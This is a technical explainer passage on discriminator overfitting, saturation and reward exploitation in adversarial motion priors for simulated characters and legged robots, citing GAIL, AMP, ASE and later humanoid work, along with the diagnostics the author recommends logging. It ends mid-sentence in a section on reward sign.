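# Discriminator overfitting and gradient penalties in adversarial motion priors

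## How a motion discriminator turns recorded clips into a reward

An adversarial motion prior (AMP) is a learned reward that encourages a simulated character or robot to move like a set of recorded clips. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for computer animation, and a year later it was running on a real robot. The user supplies reference clips, such as motion capture of a person walking, and a simple goal, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed. One neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the clips from the character's own motion. Its score becomes a style reward, which is high when the motion resembles the clips. A second network, the policy, controls the body and is trained with both this style reward and a task reward for achieving the goal.

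The policy learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It controls a body of rigid segments and joints in a physics simulator. In AMP, the policy receives the body's state (the positions, rotations and velocities of its parts) 30 times a second and outputs a target position for each joint. A spring-like controller at each joint computes the force that pulls the joint towards its target, the simulator calculates how the body moves, and a formula turns the outcome into a reward. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely.

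This procedure doesn't favour natural movement, because a flailing body can earn a reward for forward speed just as well as a walking one. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017), Merel, Tassa and colleagues rewarded a simulated humanoid only for moving forwards. When episodes started from randomized poses, it learned an unnatural sideways skip. Starting from motion-capture poses gave a better but still awkward gait. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues got a worse result when they rewarded a simulated four-legged robot only for following speed commands. It moved by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, which they judged too violent to try on the real robot.

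Robotics engineers usually deal with this by adding penalties. The hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues used for comparison has 13 style terms, most of them there to suppress this kind of behaviour. Animators more often make the character track a clip pose by pose. Tracking produces good motion, but it needs a hand-designed measure of pose error and a way to choose which pose of which clip the character should match at each moment. A clock is enough to choose the pose when there is only one clip, but a large library usually needs a separate motion planner. AMP needs neither the error measure nor the planner, because the discriminator scores how much a movement resembles the clips in general, without a particular clip as the target.

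### One training iteration

Training alternates between the two networks. One round of AMP runs like this:

1. The current policy drives the character through a batch of episodes. Each episode starts from a pose drawn at random from the clips, so the policy gets practice in the middle of a backflip before it can reach that point unaided. On most tasks an episode ends early if any part of the body except the feet touches the ground.
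2. The discriminator scores every transition, that is, every pair of consecutive states, and a fixed formula converts the score into a style reward between 0 and 1.
3. The algorithm adds the task reward. Peng and colleagues gave the two equal weight in all their task experiments: r = 0.5 · r_task + 0.5 · r_style.
4. The discriminator trains on equal-sized batches of transitions from the clips and from the policy (the latter drawn from a store that also holds motion from earlier rounds). The update pushes its score up on the clips and down on the policy's motion.
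5. The policy trains on the rewards recorded in step 3. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and limits how far a single update can move the policy. A third network, the value function, supplies the expectation.

The next round starts with a slightly better policy and a slightly different style reward. A stumbling step that scores well in the first hour may therefore score badly in the tenth, once the discriminator has trained on better attempts.

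Escontrela and colleagues trained for roughly 32,000 rounds in 16 hours. They ran 5,280 simulated robots in parallel on one graphics processor and collected 24 steps, or 0.8 seconds of motion, from each robot per round. This gave them 126,720 transitions per round and 4 billion steps in total.

Because the reward has separate terms for style and task, the policy can learn behaviors that no clip shows. Peng and colleagues trained a character to hit a distant target using clips of walking and clips of punching, none of which contained both. The character learned to walk up to the target and then punch it.

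### Why the policy gets no gradient from the discriminator

The idea of training one network against another comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In an image GAN, a generator turns random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data rather than from the generator. If both networks could represent any function, the game between them would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the data and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

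AMP uses adversarial training like an image GAN, but it cannot backpropagate the discriminator's score into the policy. In an image GAN, every step from random numbers to picture to score is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute whether making each pixel brighter would raise the score and pass that information back to the generator's weights. AMP lacks this differentiable path because the algorithm samples an action from the distribution the policy outputs, then runs it through a physics simulator that it treats as a black box.

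Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, spelled out the consequence for the whole family of methods. The policy influences the objective only through the data it generates, so the algorithm has to fall back on an estimate of the form

∇θ E[log D(s, a)] ≈ average of ∇θ log πθ(a | s) · Q(s, a).

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that a policy with weights θ gives to action a in state s, D is the discriminator's output, and Q(s, a) is the sum of log D from that point in the episode onwards. The first factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The discriminator affects the update only through Q, a number that sets the size and sign of that change, so the formula contains no derivative of D with respect to its input. AMP works the same way, with the combined reward in place of log D.

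This estimate is right on average but noisy, so it takes many rollouts. The policy can also learn only from differences in reward between transitions it has produced. If the discriminator's score rises steeply towards the reference motion only in a region the policy has never reached, the policy gets no benefit until it reaches that region by chance. If every transition it produces scores equally low (saturation), no action earns more reward than another. An image generator, by contrast, can follow a slope at its current output without having sampled anything further along it. Much of the advice on stabilizing discriminators comes from work on image GANs, where the concern is the quality of the gradient that reaches the generator. That advice applies to AMP only indirectly, through its effect on the reward values.

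Baram and colleagues made the system differentiable from end to end by training an additional network to predict the next state from the current state and action. On two small simulated tasks, a one-legged hopper and a planar walker, their policies scored about as well as the demonstrator. AMP and the robot controllers that followed it instead train with PPO, using only the value of the reward, not its gradient.

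### From GAIL to humanoid robots

AMP builds directly on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. At the time, there were two standard approaches to imitation. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, and small errors compound as the learner drifts into states that the recordings don't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function that explains the demonstrations and then optimizes a policy for it, which often means repeatedly solving a full reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop. Ho and Ermon replaced the inner loop with a discriminator that takes a state and an action as input, and alternated between one discriminator update and one policy update.

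They also showed what the ideal version of the procedure optimizes. Leaving aside an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, it minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions, here the state-action pairs that the policy visits and those that the demonstrator visits. On a simulated humanoid GAIL matched the demonstrator's score with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got past 60% of it. (Readers who go back to the original should know that its labels run the other way: a high output there means that the pair came from the policy.)

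Merel and colleagues pointed out that those demonstrations came from another trained policy with the same body in the same simulator. Human motion capture is much harder to work with because the human body differs from the simulated one, the recordings contain no motor commands, and retargeted clips often have feet floating above the floor or sinking into it.

In 2017, Merel and colleagues found in a test on a planar walker that giving the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as its states brought no benefit, so the lack of motor commands in recorded clips mattered little. Motion quality was a harder problem. Their first humanoid was trained on less than 30 seconds of walking, with joint angles among the discriminator's inputs, and its arm movements were unnaturally jerky. The gait improved dramatically once they limited the discriminator to body velocities, rotation rates, and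 the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. But several policies that had learned to get up from the floor then fell over and got up again in a loop.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) gave a theoretical basis for imitation without actions and chose a pair of consecutive states as the discriminator's input, as AMP later did. They argued that single states are not enough, particularly for cyclic movements. A photograph of a person in mid-stride could equally show them walking forwards or backwards.

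AMP combined these pieces with a task reward and several measures to stabilise training, including a gradient penalty on the discriminator. Peng and colleagues compared AMP with motion tracking on 20 single clips. They measured error as the average distance between the character's joint positions and the clip's, after stretching the two motions in time to line them up. Tracking had the lower error on 18 of the 20 clips, often by a centimetre or two. That is close for a method with no hand-designed error measure, and they describe the results as free of many of the visual artifacts in earlier adversarial work. AMP failed on one clip, a front flip, where the character instead learned to shuffle forwards and avoid falling.

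Escontrela and colleagues then applied the method to a real robot, the small four-legged A1, training its policy on 4.5 seconds of motion from a German Shepherd. The robot followed speed commands and switched from pacing to faster gaits as the commanded speed rose. In simulation, it used less energy per unit of distance than a policy trained on the 13-term reward.

The method is still widely used on humanoids. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, used it to train a Unitree G1 that crosses stairs, gaps and platforms with a depth camera. When they removed the style reward, success in simulation fell from at least 99% to zero on small boxes, upward stairs and upward platforms, but stayed above 98% on ramps, gaps, rough ground and descents. They link the failures to terrain where the robot must lift its legs high. If that's right, the clips improved how the robot's motion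 looked and also helped the policy find a movement that it had failed to find from the task reward.

In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one G1 policy to walk, run and stand up after a fall, using three reference clips. They trained two discriminators, one for a fallen or badly tilted body and one for locomotion. The real robot performs the full sequence, though they give no success rate. In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (November 2026) reported 29 successes in 30 obstacle trials on another humanoid, the Noetix E1. They halved the weight of the style reward late in training so that the robot could put its hands and knees where its own proportions required.

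Some groups avoid adversarial methods altogether. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training the Atlas humanoid on human motion, describes AMP as the representative adversarial approach and lists unstable training among the reasons for not using this class of methods.

### The discriminator's inputs and the size of its dataset

For both states of a transition, Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator the linear and angular velocity of the root (the pelvis), the rotation and velocity of every joint, and the positions of end-effectors such as the hands and feet. The root velocities and end-effector positions are measured relative to the character's heading, so walking north produces the same values as walking east. None of these features describe the task, so the same clips and the same kind of discriminator can be used for many tasks.

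Small changes to this list can matter a good deal. When joint velocities were left out of it, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground tended to settle into a fixed pose on the floor, even though two consecutive poses ought to be enough to work out those velocities.

Later systems often use longer windows and more channels. Sun and colleagues feed in four frames of 402 numbers each, including joint torques, contacts and 231 terrain heights. Motion capture doesn't record torques, so they first trained policies to track the clips in simulation and recorded the simulated motor torques. The extra channels let the discriminator take into account whether a movement suits the terrain, but it might also use any of them to tell the two datasets apart by differences that have little to do with style. Even the basic inputs carry some of this risk, since a human clip may contain motion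 that the robot cannot physically reproduce.

The reference data can be tiny. Peng and colleagues' largest dataset holds 434 seconds of motion from 56 clips, but the clips in their single-clip experiments last between 0.45 seconds (a dog's canter) and 2.93 seconds (a person crawling). At 30 steps a second, that is about 13 transitions for the shortest and 88 for the longest. Training a policy took them 100 to 300 million samples of the character's own motion.

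Ho and Ermon pointed out in 2016 that a finite set of samples assigns zero probability to most of the states a demonstrator could visit, so a policy that matched the samples perfectly would have to avoid every state missing from the recordings. AMP's discriminator has hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, which is ample capacity to memorize 13 transitions.

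## Recognizing a discriminator that separates too well

Researchers use the word overfitting for three faults in a discriminator. It may memorize the reference clips, or it may fit the policy's latest rollouts and forget the earlier ones. It may also separate the reference data from the policy data perfectly, so that every transition from the policy gets the same low score. It matters which fault a training run has, because adding more clips can fix memorization without fixing perfect separation.

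### Memorization, recency and perfect separation

Memorization is overfitting in the textbook sense, meaning that a discriminator does well on its training data and poorly on new data from the same source. The usual test is to score it on held-out data. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) reports discriminators that classified over 98% of training images correctly but only 50–55% of held-out images, which is no better than guessing. The choice of regularization made no difference. The researchers accepted this because they saw a discriminator's job as turning the training data into a useful signal for the generator, which doesn't require it to generalize. A motion discriminator that has memorized a 13-transition clip could likewise give a useful signal, provided that its score still falls gradually as a movement departs from the clip.

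*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) applied the test to adversarial imitation, using unseen trajectories from the expert that produced the demonstrations. On Catcher and Enduro, more demonstrations sharply reduced the share of expert play that the discriminator wrongly rejected. On Enduro, a compact encoding of the screen also greatly reduced these errors, and the discriminator made fewer of them with 1,024 encoded frames than with 16,834 raw frames. But the policies gained more from extra data than from the encoding, so less memorization did not guarantee a better policy.

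A discriminator can overfit to the policy's latest rollouts, which change every round. If it trains only on the newest batch, it can learn whatever distinguishes this round's stumble from the reference clips and stop rejecting the stumble from ten rounds earlier. Peng and colleagues give this as their reason for drawing policy transitions from a replay buffer, which stores motion from past rounds.

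A discriminator can separate reference motion from the robot's motion perfectly with no generalization error. Suppose a calibration error in the motion capture left one elbow bent a degree past the robot's joint limit throughout every clip. A discriminator that classifies by elbow angle will label every transition correctly, including those from clips it has never seen. But its score is useless as a reward, because the robot gets the same low value whether it walks well or falls over.

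*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) addresses discriminators that rely on irrelevant features of this kind. The method collects observations from the early frames of demonstrations and of the agent's own episodes, before either has begun the task. Anything that separates these two sets must be irrelevant to the task, so the method trains the discriminator not to distinguish them. A similar comparison would work as a test for motion. If a discriminator can separate clips from rollouts while both bodies are standing still, it is probably using something other than the intended style.

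All three faults produce high accuracy on the current training data. Two further measurements help to tell them apart:

| Fault | Score on held-out clips | Score on rollouts from earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Low, like the policy's motion | Low |
| Fit to the latest rollouts | High | Often high |
| Perfect separation | High | Low |

### The perfect-discriminator theorems

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) derives conditions under which a perfect discriminator must exist. Here, P_r is the distribution of the reference data, P_g is the distribution of the generated data (the policy's transitions), and D(x) is the discriminator's output, a probability between 0 and 1. The discriminator has accuracy 1 if, with probability 1, it outputs 1 on reference data and 0 on generated data.

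Their Theorem 2.1 covers distributions that don't overlap. If the supports of P_r and P_g lie in two disjoint compact (closed and bounded) sets M and P, there is a smooth discriminator D* with accuracy 1 and

∇ₓD*(x) = 0 for every x in M ∪ P.

The proof uses the gap between two such sets, which has some width δ > 0. Let D* equal 1 within δ/3 of M and 0 within δ/3 of P, with a smooth transition in between. D* is then constant around each data point, so its gradient there is zero.

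Theorem 2.2 allows the supports to meet, but assumes that they lie on two closed manifolds (curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts) with fewer dimensions than the space around them. Wherever the manifolds meet, their tangent directions must together span the whole space. If they don't, Arjovsky and Bottou say that the manifolds "perfectly align", and the theorem doesn't apply. Each distribution must also be continuous on its own manifold, so that negligible subsets have zero probability. Under these conditions there is again a discriminator with accuracy 1, and its slope is zero at almost every data point. For example, two curves that cross once on a sheet of paper share a single point. A random draw from either curve has zero probability of landing on that point, so how a classifier labels it doesn't affect accuracy. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that randomly nudging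 the two manifolds, however slightly, removes perfect alignment with probability 1.

Under the same conditions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions equals log 2, its maximum, no matter how close the manifolds are. GAIL minimizes this divergence in the ideal case. A gait that is a millimetre off in every pose can therefore have the same divergence from the clips as a body thrashing on the floor.

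A trained network only approximates D*, but a close approximation still causes problems. For an image generator, Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if D is within ε of D* in value and slope combined, the gradient of the original GAN loss that reaches the generator is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. AMP's policy receives reward values instead of this gradient. Because D* is 0 on the policy's motion, a discriminator within ε of it scores all of that motion between 0 and ε.

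Early rollouts meet the first theorem's condition almost by definition, because an untrained policy topples or flails and none of the clips show that. Small datasets also meet it, because the discriminator trains on finite samples, and any two finite sets without a common point are disjoint and compact. In principle, a discriminator can therefore always separate a clip of 88 transitions from a batch of policy transitions that repeats none of them exactly, even if the policy is excellent. Perfect accuracy would then be a form of memorization, which testing on a held-out clip would reveal. In 2016, Baram and colleagues found that with few expert examples, their discriminator could always distinguish the expert from the policy unless they added noise to the expert data. In theory, noise helps because continuous noise spreads a distribution over the full space, and noise on both sides makes the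 two distributions overlap.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* that the second theorem also applies to imitation learning, because the policy network maps low-dimensional states into the discriminator's high-dimensional input space. AMP's features fit this description because the positions of the hands and feet largely follow from the joint rotations, and each three-dimensional rotation is stored as six numbers. The features therefore cannot vary independently, and the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the input space.

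The assumption about alignment is less plausible for motion than for images. Clips retargeted to the character's skeleton obey the same constraints as the policy's motion, so both lie on the same surface, and a random perturbation off that surface would describe an impossible body. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a perfect discriminator exists when the motion library is large and varied and the policy is good.

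### What a flat or arbitrary score does to the policy

Suppose that saturation is complete and every transition earns the same reward c. If the episode has a fixed length, the sum of future rewards Q depends only on how many steps remain, and no action can change it. The expected policy gradient in any state s is then

E[∇θ log πθ(a | s) · Q] = Q ∫ πθ(a | s) ∇θ log πθ(a | s) da = Q ∇θ ∫ πθ(a | s) da = Q ∇θ 1 = 0.

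The middle step uses π ∇log π = ∇π, and the last step uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Any single batch will still give a non-zero estimate because it contains a finite number of random actions, but the estimate is pure noise, so the style reward adds variance to the update without giving it a direction.

This result depends on the fixed episode length. Most AMP tasks end the episode when the character falls, so a constant positive reward favours staying upright longer, in any style, while a constant negative reward favours falling early. *Push the Limit* (2026), a method for teaching a full-size humanoid to sprint, uses a style reward that cannot go below zero to avoid favouring early falls.

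Saturation can also make the reward erratic, depending on the formula. Some imitation methods use log D as the reward, which drops without limit as D approaches 0. A transition with D = 0.0001 gets a reward of −9.2, and one with D = 0.000001 gets −13.8. The discriminator classifies both with practical certainty, but the gap of 4.6 affects the policy update as if it reflected a real difference in quality. Diwan and colleagues describe the resulting updates as arbitrary.

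The loss also doesn't constrain the discriminator's scores for movements that appear in neither dataset, because it contains terms only for reference transitions and policy transitions. The proof of Theorem 2.1 works with any smooth curve across the gap. In a real network, the scores there depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the training history. The policy produces such movements after every update and whenever a random action leads to something new. Until the discriminator has trained on a new movement, its score may be high or low regardless of how natural the movement looks. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that PPO's limit on the size of each update probably reduces this effect.

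In one example, a point has to travel through an L-shaped maze, as it does in the demonstrations. The reward for the same step from the same position changed during training because the discriminator kept lowering its scores for the positions the policy was currently visiting.

### Three experiments on AMP's discriminator

Diwan and colleagues also examined AMP itself, on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. They trained the policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, froze it, and kept training the discriminator with the original GAN's cross-entropy loss. The reward, recorded over several independent rollouts, varied widely, though less for policies that had trained longer. They attribute the smaller variation to a growing overlap between the policy's motion and the clips.

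This is weaker evidence of a faulty discriminator than it seems. A frozen policy still produces different rollouts from different starting poses, so some strides are better than others, and a good reward should vary with them. Scoring the same recorded rollouts with successive versions of the discriminator would have isolated the discriminator's effect on the reward.

In another experiment, they perturbed transitions from the clips by increasing amounts and scored them at several points in training. The average score fell with distance, as it should. But at every distance the standard deviation was large compared with the mean, so two transitions equally far from the data could receive very different rewards. Part of this spread may be legitimate, since the same numerical change doesn't disrupt a walk equally at the hip and at the wrist. The falling average means that the discriminator in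 an ordinary AMP run keeps some information about how far a movement is from the clips, unlike the flat function in the theorems.

The most direct way to test the theorems is to repeat an experiment that Arjovsky and Bottou ran on images. They trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1 even against the 25-pass generator, whose images were already very good. In some cases this took fewer than 50 iterations. In the most extreme case, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 iterations.

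Diwan and colleagues did the same with AMP policies trained on 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples, against a dataset of 74 walking clips. The retrained discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 iterations. Its input gradient and its scores on the policy's motion both fell rapidly towards 0.

The speed is striking, but even the most trained of these policies had trained on only 5 million samples, while a full walking run in the same paper takes 60 million. Diwan and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out clips, so the result could reflect memorization as well as true separation. Their settings for AMP also include a gradient penalty, which would lower the input gradient in any case. In normal training, the policy changes after every round, so the discriminator never trains to convergence against a fixed policy.

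They admit they cannot explain why adversarial imitation, despite all this, works about as well as methods like theirs, which learn the reward before the policy starts training. They suggest that the constantly changing input keeps the discriminator from becoming perfect. Starting episodes from clip poses may also help, since even an untrained policy then spends its first moments close to the reference motion, and its transitions are not all equally bad.

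The survey by Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, also places the danger early in training, when the policy's motion is still far from the clips. The discriminator quickly becomes overconfident and leaves the policy without an informative reward. They consider this worst on rough terrain and in manipulation, where the policy must explore a lot before finding anything useful. They treat mode collapse, in which the policy settles on a narrow subset of the reference motions, as a separate failure. To avoid saturation, *Push the Limit* replaces AMP's least-squares loss with a Wasserstein loss, which is intended to keep the signal informative when the distributions of policy and reference motion are far apart.

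### Why accuracy near 50% is no guarantee

A policy can be poor even when the discriminator's accuracy is near chance, as *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) shows. The paper used GAIL to train an agent to play Klask, a two-player table game similar to air hockey, in which each player steers a magnetic peg to hit a ball into the opponent's goal. By the usual signs, training went well. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, just below the 0.693 of pure guessing, and its accuracy was 55–60%. But the agent played poorly and drifted passively towards the centre of the board. It also ended more episodes with its peg in a goal than a policy trained by behavioural cloning did (0.201 per episode against 0.157).

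To find out what the discriminator had learned, they took expert transitions from a validation set, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and scored the results. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0), so the discriminator had picked up a real feature of expert play, staying close to the ball. But the signal was weak. Over the whole sweep, the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to probabilities between 0.50 and 0.52.

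Sohm and colleagues warn against blaming the poor play on this narrow range. The expert's commands stayed within ±0.2 m/s, while the agent could command up to ±1.0 m/s and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator also received the actions, so it may have told the agent from the expert by speed alone. They also froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's samples rose above 0.75, which can keep accuracy moderate no matter how badly the agent plays. The GAIL results come from a single trained policy, so they show only that moderate accuracy and a poor reward can occur together.

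Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, found accuracy just as uninformative in robot manipulation. They used a discriminator's score to train a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Before this training, the model succeeded in putting an object on a plate in 26.2% of attempts. Afterward, it succeeded in 25.4% when the discriminator's accuracy approached 0.998, and in about 26% when the discriminator was trained more weakly and its accuracy stayed at 0.7–0.8.

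A later version, with an accuracy of about 0.78, also stayed at 26.2% success. When Zhu and Wang used the same discriminator recipe with a policy learning rate 25 times higher, success reached 68.8%. The runs differed in length and some other settings, so they don't prove that the learning rate made the difference, but they do show that the same discriminator recipe can be present in both failed and successful runs. A brief rise in success doesn't show that the reward works either, because even a reward of random noise temporarily peaked at 42% in training rollouts.

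### What to log

The discriminator's accuracy is more informative when logged separately for the clips and for the policy's transitions, because an average of 75% could mean 75% on both or 100% on one and 50% on the other. Accuracy near 100% is expected in the first rounds. If it persists, comparing it with accuracy on held-out clips and on old rollouts can help reveal memorization. The held-out data needs to be whole clips, not random transitions, because neighbouring frames of one clip are almost identical and would hide memorization.

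Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give a convenient formula for the comparison with held-out data:

r_v = (mean training score − mean held-out score) / (mean training score − mean generated score).

An r_v of 0 means no memorization, and 1 means the discriminator scores held-out data like generated data. Suppose the mean logit is 2 on the training clips and −2 on the policy's motion. If held-out clips average 1.9, r_v is 0.025 and the discriminator is separating the datasets by something that generalizes. If they average −1.5, r_v is 0.875 and the discriminator has mostly memorized the training clips.

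With a single short clip, there is no data to hold out for validation. Karras and colleagues preferred a second measure, r_t, which is the average sign of the logit on real samples and needs only training data. They adjusted their image augmentation to keep r_t near 0.6, which corresponds to positive logits on 80% of real samples. For motion, r_t is harder to interpret because it reaches 1 both when the discriminator memorizes the training data and when it separates real from generated motion perfectly.

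Histograms of the logits for the clips and the policy, plotted on the same chart, show how far apart the discriminator scores them. When Karras and colleagues trained on small subsets of a photo collection, the two histograms overlapped at first and then drifted apart. Image quality began to deteriorate at about the point where they no longer overlapped enough, which came earlier with less data. Two narrow peaks far apart indicate saturation. Two histograms concentrated at the same value may mean that the policy matches the clips, or that the discriminator has learned too little to be useful. A sweep over one meaningful feature, like the one in Klask, helps to distinguish these cases. Raw scores are better for these plots than rewards, which can hide differences because AMP's formula returns 0 for every score of −1 or lower.

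The **spread of the style reward within a batch** is the closest of the four measurements to what the policy learns from. A standard deviation near zero means that the reward is nearly the same for every transition. The spread relative to that of the task reward also matters. At equal weights, a style reward that varies by 0.01 has little influence beside a task reward that varies by 0.3. A wide spread proves less, since random noise also has one. Some algorithms also scale up a tiny spread, whether it reflects quality or noise. Zhu and Wang, for example, do this by dividing each group of returns by its standard deviation.

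It also helps to rescore the same batch of transitions every few hundred rounds. Because the batch is fixed, any change in its scores comes from the discriminator. The scores normally decline slowly as the policy improves, but if the ranking of the transitions keeps changing, the policy is optimizing an unstable reward.

**The norm of the input gradient** ∇ₓD can be measured at reference and policy transitions, using the same feature scaling for both. Values near zero at both, together with widely separated scores, suggest that the discriminator has the plateaus described by the perfect-discriminator theorems. Very large values mean that a tiny change in movement can change the reward sharply. A gradient penalty lowers the norm by design, so a small value in a penalized run is a concern only if the reward spread has also collapsed.

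## How policies exploit a faulty style reward, and how to detect it

A policy exploits the style reward when it gets a high reward for behaviour that doesn't resemble the clips in the intended way. Exploitation differs from failed learning, in which the reward stays low and flat, so the policy has no differences in reward to learn from and the motion never improves. It also differs from artifacts that the discriminator cannot detect, such as excessive motor torques when its inputs contain only positions and velocities.

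The reported cases have four main causes. A policy may converge on a safe behaviour and never find the intended one, or it may repeat a few easy clips and never reproduce the rest. The sign of the reward may favour long or short episodes regardless of the motion. The policy may also drift into movements that the discriminator happens to score highly. The remedies depend on the cause. Better exploration, for example, won't help if the reward is higher for falling than for walking.

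### Safe behaviour that falls short of the clip

The best-known case is the front flip in AMP. Peng and colleagues trained a character on a single 1.65-second clip with no task reward, but it learned to shuffle forwards without falling. Its time-warped pose error was 0.425 m, against 0.278 m for motion tracking. Tracking also did badly, as this was its highest error on any of the 20 clips. AMP's error had a standard deviation of only 0.010 m across three training runs, so the shuffle was probably not limited to one run.

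A calculation with invented rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose shuffling earns 0.1 per step, while an attempted flip earns 0.6 per step for 15 steps, until the character lands on its back and the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before, and a steady reward is worth 100 times its value per step. Shuffling is then worth 10 and the failed flip 8.4. A character that could land the flip and keep earning 0.6 would collect 60, but the policy would first have to go through many failed attempts, each earning less than shuffling. The policy therefore gets stuck even though the reward is correctly higher for a successful flip than for shuffling.

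Tracking methods can avoid the trap by ending an episode as soon as the pose strays too far from the clip, which cuts the shuffle short. Peng and colleagues point out that AMP cannot directly use this rule, because it doesn't specify which pose the character should be in at a given moment. Tracking's good results depend partly on the rule. When Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned it off in *SMP* to compare several methods on equal terms, some tracking runs got stuck on a spin kick and a cartwheel. On the cartwheel, the average error was 0.243 m for tracking and 0.043 m for AMP. Even so, according to *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for motion imitation, AMP is more prone than tracking to local optima, especially on highly dynamic motions.

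Policies trained on ordinary walking can fail in the same way. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, trained a simulated G1 humanoid on seven seconds of walking, again with no task reward. When episodes started from poses in the clip, the AMP policy walked at 0.478 m/s. When every episode started from the robot's default pose, the policy learned to stand still. It never fell in 1,024 test episodes, but its speed was 0.000 m/s and its leg joints moved through only 2.7% of the range in the clip. The policy trained with their method walked at 0.338 m/s from the same starting pose and fell 129 times, so ranking the policies by falls alone would have put the motionless one first.

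The comparison by Zou and colleagues used one training seed and a budget of 50 million transitions. After 30 million, the policy trained with their own method was moving at only 0.005 m/s, so the AMP policy might also have begun to walk with more training. They also caution that their experiments don't show that saturation alone explains AMP's behaviour.

Changing the starting poses, as they did, is a good test for this cause. If the intended motion appears once episodes start in the middle of it, the problem was exploration. Another useful test is to score a good rollout of the same motion, for instance from a tracking policy, with the final discriminator. If the good rollout earns more over a whole episode than the safe behaviour, the policy is stuck in a local optimum; if it earns less, the reward is at fault.

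The character that held a fixed pose on the floor instead of rolling probably belongs in the second group. Peng and colleagues don't end episodes on a fall for contact-rich motions such as rolling, so lying still didn't make the episode any longer. Adding joint velocities to the discriminator's inputs reduced the problem, which suggests that the discriminator had been giving a motionless body too high a score.

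### Repeating the easiest clips

In mode collapse, the policy performs only a few of the motions in the dataset, though each transition may look natural and earn a high reward. Peng and colleagues report that AMP is prone to this with large, varied datasets, and that the policy may ignore clips that would suit the task better.

*ASE* (2022), a successor to AMP that trains one policy to perform many skills, contains a clear case of this problem and a way to measure it. Its dataset has 187 clips, about 30 minutes of motion, including a gladiator with a sword and shield. The policy receives a random code as an extra input, and two added training terms encourage it to move differently for different codes. *ASE* measures coverage by generating 1,000 trajectories and matching each transition to the closest one in the dataset. It then assigns each trajectory to the clip with the most matches and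 counts the trajectories assigned to each clip.

With both terms, the trajectories spread fairly evenly over the clips. Without them, a large share matched a single clip of someone standing idle, and performance on later tasks also suffered. A second policy that had to knock over a target by choosing among the skills learned without these terms reached a normalized return of 0.21, compared with 0.82 for the full method.

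Coverage counts are reliable only if the distance to each match is also measured, because every transition has a closest match, even when the character has fallen over. The counts also need to be compared with the make-up of the dataset, because a policy that stands still 20% of the time hasn't collapsed if 20% of the footage shows standing.

*ASE* also tested whether the policy could move between skills by changing the code partway through a trajectory and recording which clips matched before and after the change. The full method produced about 10% of all possible pairs of clips, and the versions without the extra terms produced far fewer. A policy can therefore cover many clips and still be unable to switch freely between them.

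If a policy follows commands, sweeping over the commands is a simpler check. Peng and colleagues trained a character on 56 walking, jogging and running clips, and it changed gait as the target speed rose. A character trained only on the walking clips walked at every target speed, and its normalized return was 0.46, compared with 0.90 for the full dataset. If a policy trained on the full dataset collapsed to walking, a plot of its actual speed against target speed would show the same plateau.

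A policy trained with two style rewards can also collapse onto one of them. *MAAIP* (2023) trains characters to fight using one discriminator for interactions between two people and another for the motion of a single person. When the single-person reward was weighted too heavily, the characters could ignore the opponent and just follow the commanded direction. The agents also seemed to exploit the interaction data for high reward at the expense of natural movement, particularly when the commanded direction changed. Both observations are visual judgements, without a coverage count.

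Some later systems give both networks a label for the type of motion. Li and colleagues note in their survey that the collapse can still happen within each label. A policy told to run will run, but it may always run in the same way.

### Rewards that favour survival or an early fall

Some formulas for turning a discriminator's output into a reward produce only positive rewards, and others only negative ones. Reinforcement learning normally counts reward after an episode ends as zero, so positive rewards can favour long episodes and negative rewards can favour short ones, whatever the discriminator has learned.

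Suppose that early in training every transition earns −0.5, and the discount factor is again 0.99. A character that never falls collects

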